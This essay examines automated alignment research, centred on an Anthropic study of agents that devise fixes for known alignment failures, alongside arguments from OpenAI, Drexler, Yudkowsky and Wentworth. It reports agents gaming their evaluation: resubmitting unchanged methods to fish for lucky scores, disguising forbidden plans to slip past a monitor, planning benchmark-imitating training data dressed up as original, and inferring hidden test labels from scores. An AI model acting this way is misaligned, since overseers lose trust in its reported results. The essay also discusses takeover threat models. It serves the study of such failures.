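Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. People had chosen the sets of benchmarks, and this choice was important to the result.

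The agents mostly refined published ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique that builds on earlier research. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer the better of two answers.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and each person had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

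On three of the seven, however, every human idea failed the check for lost abilities or scored zero. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours. The people submitted one idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods.

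One of Anthropic's charts makes the human ideas look worse than they were. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap for deception and the researchers closing 20%, but the researchers' figure is the average of six proposals. Anthropic also says the best agent method did 20% better than the best human one, so the best human method must have closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap.

In another test, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 from an idea the agents chose themselves, with similar results. This suggests that an expert's choice of starting point adds little when the problem already has a large literature. It doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas, because all of the agents had the same survey of human research. In the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, giving each agent a different, vague direction had helped a lot, because the agents otherwise settled on the same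 few ideas.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In some of the others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. The agents often described such plans in their reasoning, which made the cheating easier to catch. A model that hid its plans could have cheated more often than was detected.

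In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the automated audit that guided Sonnet 5's search also produced the final score. The released model had not been selected using that audit in the same way, so the two models may differ more on other measures.

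The word "well-characterized" in the paper's title is an important limit, because the agents could only work on failures that somebody had already identified and learned to measure. The title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves the word out. All these results come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, using Anthropic's own models as the researchers.

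### Work that nobody can score

An agent that cheats on a benchmark at least leaves something to detect. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if agents never sabotage their work, the results may contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, because alignment research includes vaguely defined tasks, many of which people can't supervise well. A company would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe.

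More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing an error, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If they all miss the same errors, the chance is still 30%. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and so are people who learned from the same papers.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2025, separates empirical alignment research from conceptual work because experiments give people something to check besides the argument itself. He suggests using automated empirical researchers to improve how people evaluate both AI output and the process that produced it. Better evaluation would then make it safer to automate conceptual work.

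For example, agents could run thousands of experiments in which AI reviewers look for errors planted in an argument. The scores would show which kinds of review work best on planted errors, but a reviewer that finds these may still miss a mistaken assumption that everyone in the field shares.

Anthropic hopes for something similar from the teacher and student experiments. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to judge vaguer research tasks. The uneven results on code and the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that agents are not yet close to finding one.

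### The argument for narrower systems

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed building an AI that could do alignment research faster and better than people. It argued that "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains would be enough to match human researchers. OpenAI expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people. It also believed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI help. In one of its experiments, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critical comments written by a model.

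The narrower AI that OpenAI had in mind would still be trained on broad data. Its plan recommended language models partly because they have already learned a great deal about human values from the internet. The plan also noted that these models were not independent agents "out of the box". That was reassuring in 2022, but it hardly describes a system that does research alone for two days. OpenAI itself acknowledged the plan's main weakness, which is that the least capable model that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless alignment is solved first.

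*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a different way to limit AI systems, which is to build many separate services, each with its own task, instead of one agent that does everything. No service needs every ability, and developers can limit each one's knowledge, memory and resources. In alignment research, one service might propose training methods, another might look for flaws in them and a third might run the tests. If the services are independent, they can check one another.

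Drexler also thinks that a service can have broad knowledge and still do a limited job. A translation system benefits from knowing about law, cooking and football, but it only translates. He warns that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that interacting services might start to behave like an agent. In 2023, he acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model can now provide many.

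Chen and colleagues' system divides the work similarly, using different programs to propose, approve and score each method. But the same model proposed the methods and approved the code, so the system has some of the benefits of separate services without the independence that Drexler wanted.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent built only for safety fine-tuning. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak more than methods that don't adapt to their results did. This supports OpenAI's expectation for one kind of empirical work, but has little bearing on conceptual research.

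### The objections of Yudkowsky and Wentworth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that limited systems can do enough. *AGI Ruin* (2022) is his best-known statement of why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He thinks that whoever first builds AGI will have to use it for a "pivotal act" that stops others from building a dangerous one. In *On AGI Ruin*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Yudkowsky's view that all known pivotal acts require a powerful AGI. In a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that if such an act didn't require superintelligence, people could already do it.

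This argument is mainly about how powerful an AI has to be, so it applies to a research assistant only if the research needs that much power too. An assistant that tested a thousand training methods would not stop anybody from building a dangerous system, but it might teach people something they need to know to build a safe one. The argument is stronger for conceptual work, where researchers have to reason about systems that nobody has built and can't just test one method after another.

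John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, thinks the main obstacle is the person using the AI. He compares this person to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert can't get the client to understand why this is impossible. Similarly, people who don't understand alignment may ask the wrong questions, choose an AI that only sounds like an expert, and accept a bad answer, with no reason to try again if they can't tell that anything is wrong.

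Wentworth concludes that people who want to hand alignment research to an AI should first learn more about alignment themselves. He expects even partial understanding to help. A better interface could prevent some mistakes too, but its designer would need the same expertise.

His objection applies to broad and narrow assistants, but a narrow one probably needs a client who asks better questions, because a tool that can only return training methods will return one whatever the client asks. A general-purpose model can sometimes point out that a question makes no sense.

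In a review published with the essay, the reviewer replies that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing one, since otherwise somebody who solved alignment could never convince anyone else. The reviewer thinks people could make some use of an AI's proposals if they moved slowly and guarded against deception, but worries that a reckless company would follow its AI's reckless advice.

The results of Chen and colleagues fit this reply when good benchmarks exist, since a person can check a method's scores without being able to invent it. But somebody still has to know whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, and a user who can't judge that is in the same position as Wentworth's client.

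### What a research assistant could do without

Some people hope to make an assistant safe by limiting what it knows. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum (on the page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*) suggests hiding so much about the physical world and human biology that the AI couldn't plan a takeover. People would use only solutions they could verify or test.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, which was meant to put the knowledge back. But the models could still use the missing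 information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

This partly narrows the training data, and it suits alignment research well. Few tasks in the earlier table require knowledge of dangerous viruses, and most documents about these viruses use distinctive words that a filter can find. The models were small, though, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

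Coding is much harder to leave out. An assistant that couldn't write programs could do almost nothing in the "build" and "run" rows for training studies or interpretability. It could still discuss ideas, but people find that part of the work hardest to check. However, an AI would also need to be able to write a training program to train a dangerous successor.

Knowledge of AI systems has the same problem. To design a better test for deception, an assistant has to know how models deceive and how current tests catch them. A model could use the same knowledge to pass the test while remaining deceptive. One of the agents that Chen and colleagues caught planned to write training data that imitated a sycophancy benchmark, varying the wording enough to defend the data as original. It could do this because it knew what the benchmark was like, and it needed that knowledge to do its job.

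If a developer filtered out all the papers on AI safety, the assistant would still have to read them before it could contribute anything new. Developers can more easily limit what an assistant can reach, produce or decide. The table shows what happened when researchers tried some of these restrictions.

| Restriction | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access, but a survey of the literature | Chen and colleagues | No loss they could detect |
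| No survey of the literature | Chen and colleagues | Gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7% |
| Can write training data but not invent training methods | Chen and colleagues | Closed 65% of the gap, with no unrestricted agent for comparison |
| Must follow fixed research steps | Wen, Qiu and colleagues | Worse than free agents in early trials |
| No hazardous biology in pretraining | O'Brien and colleagues | No loss in unrelated abilities |

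The first two results come from single runs on sycophancy, so they are only suggestive. They fit the idea that an assistant needs the research literature more than the open internet. The fixed steps probably did harm because they pushed agents into full experiments before they had tried an idea in a small test. Unlike the loss of internet access, which removed only a tool, the fixed steps took away a decision that requires judgment.

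Limits on access leave the model's knowledge and abilities intact, so they work only while the barriers hold. In the teacher and student experiment, the researchers removed every test label from the agents' computers and sent back only a score. The agents used the score to work out some of the labels.
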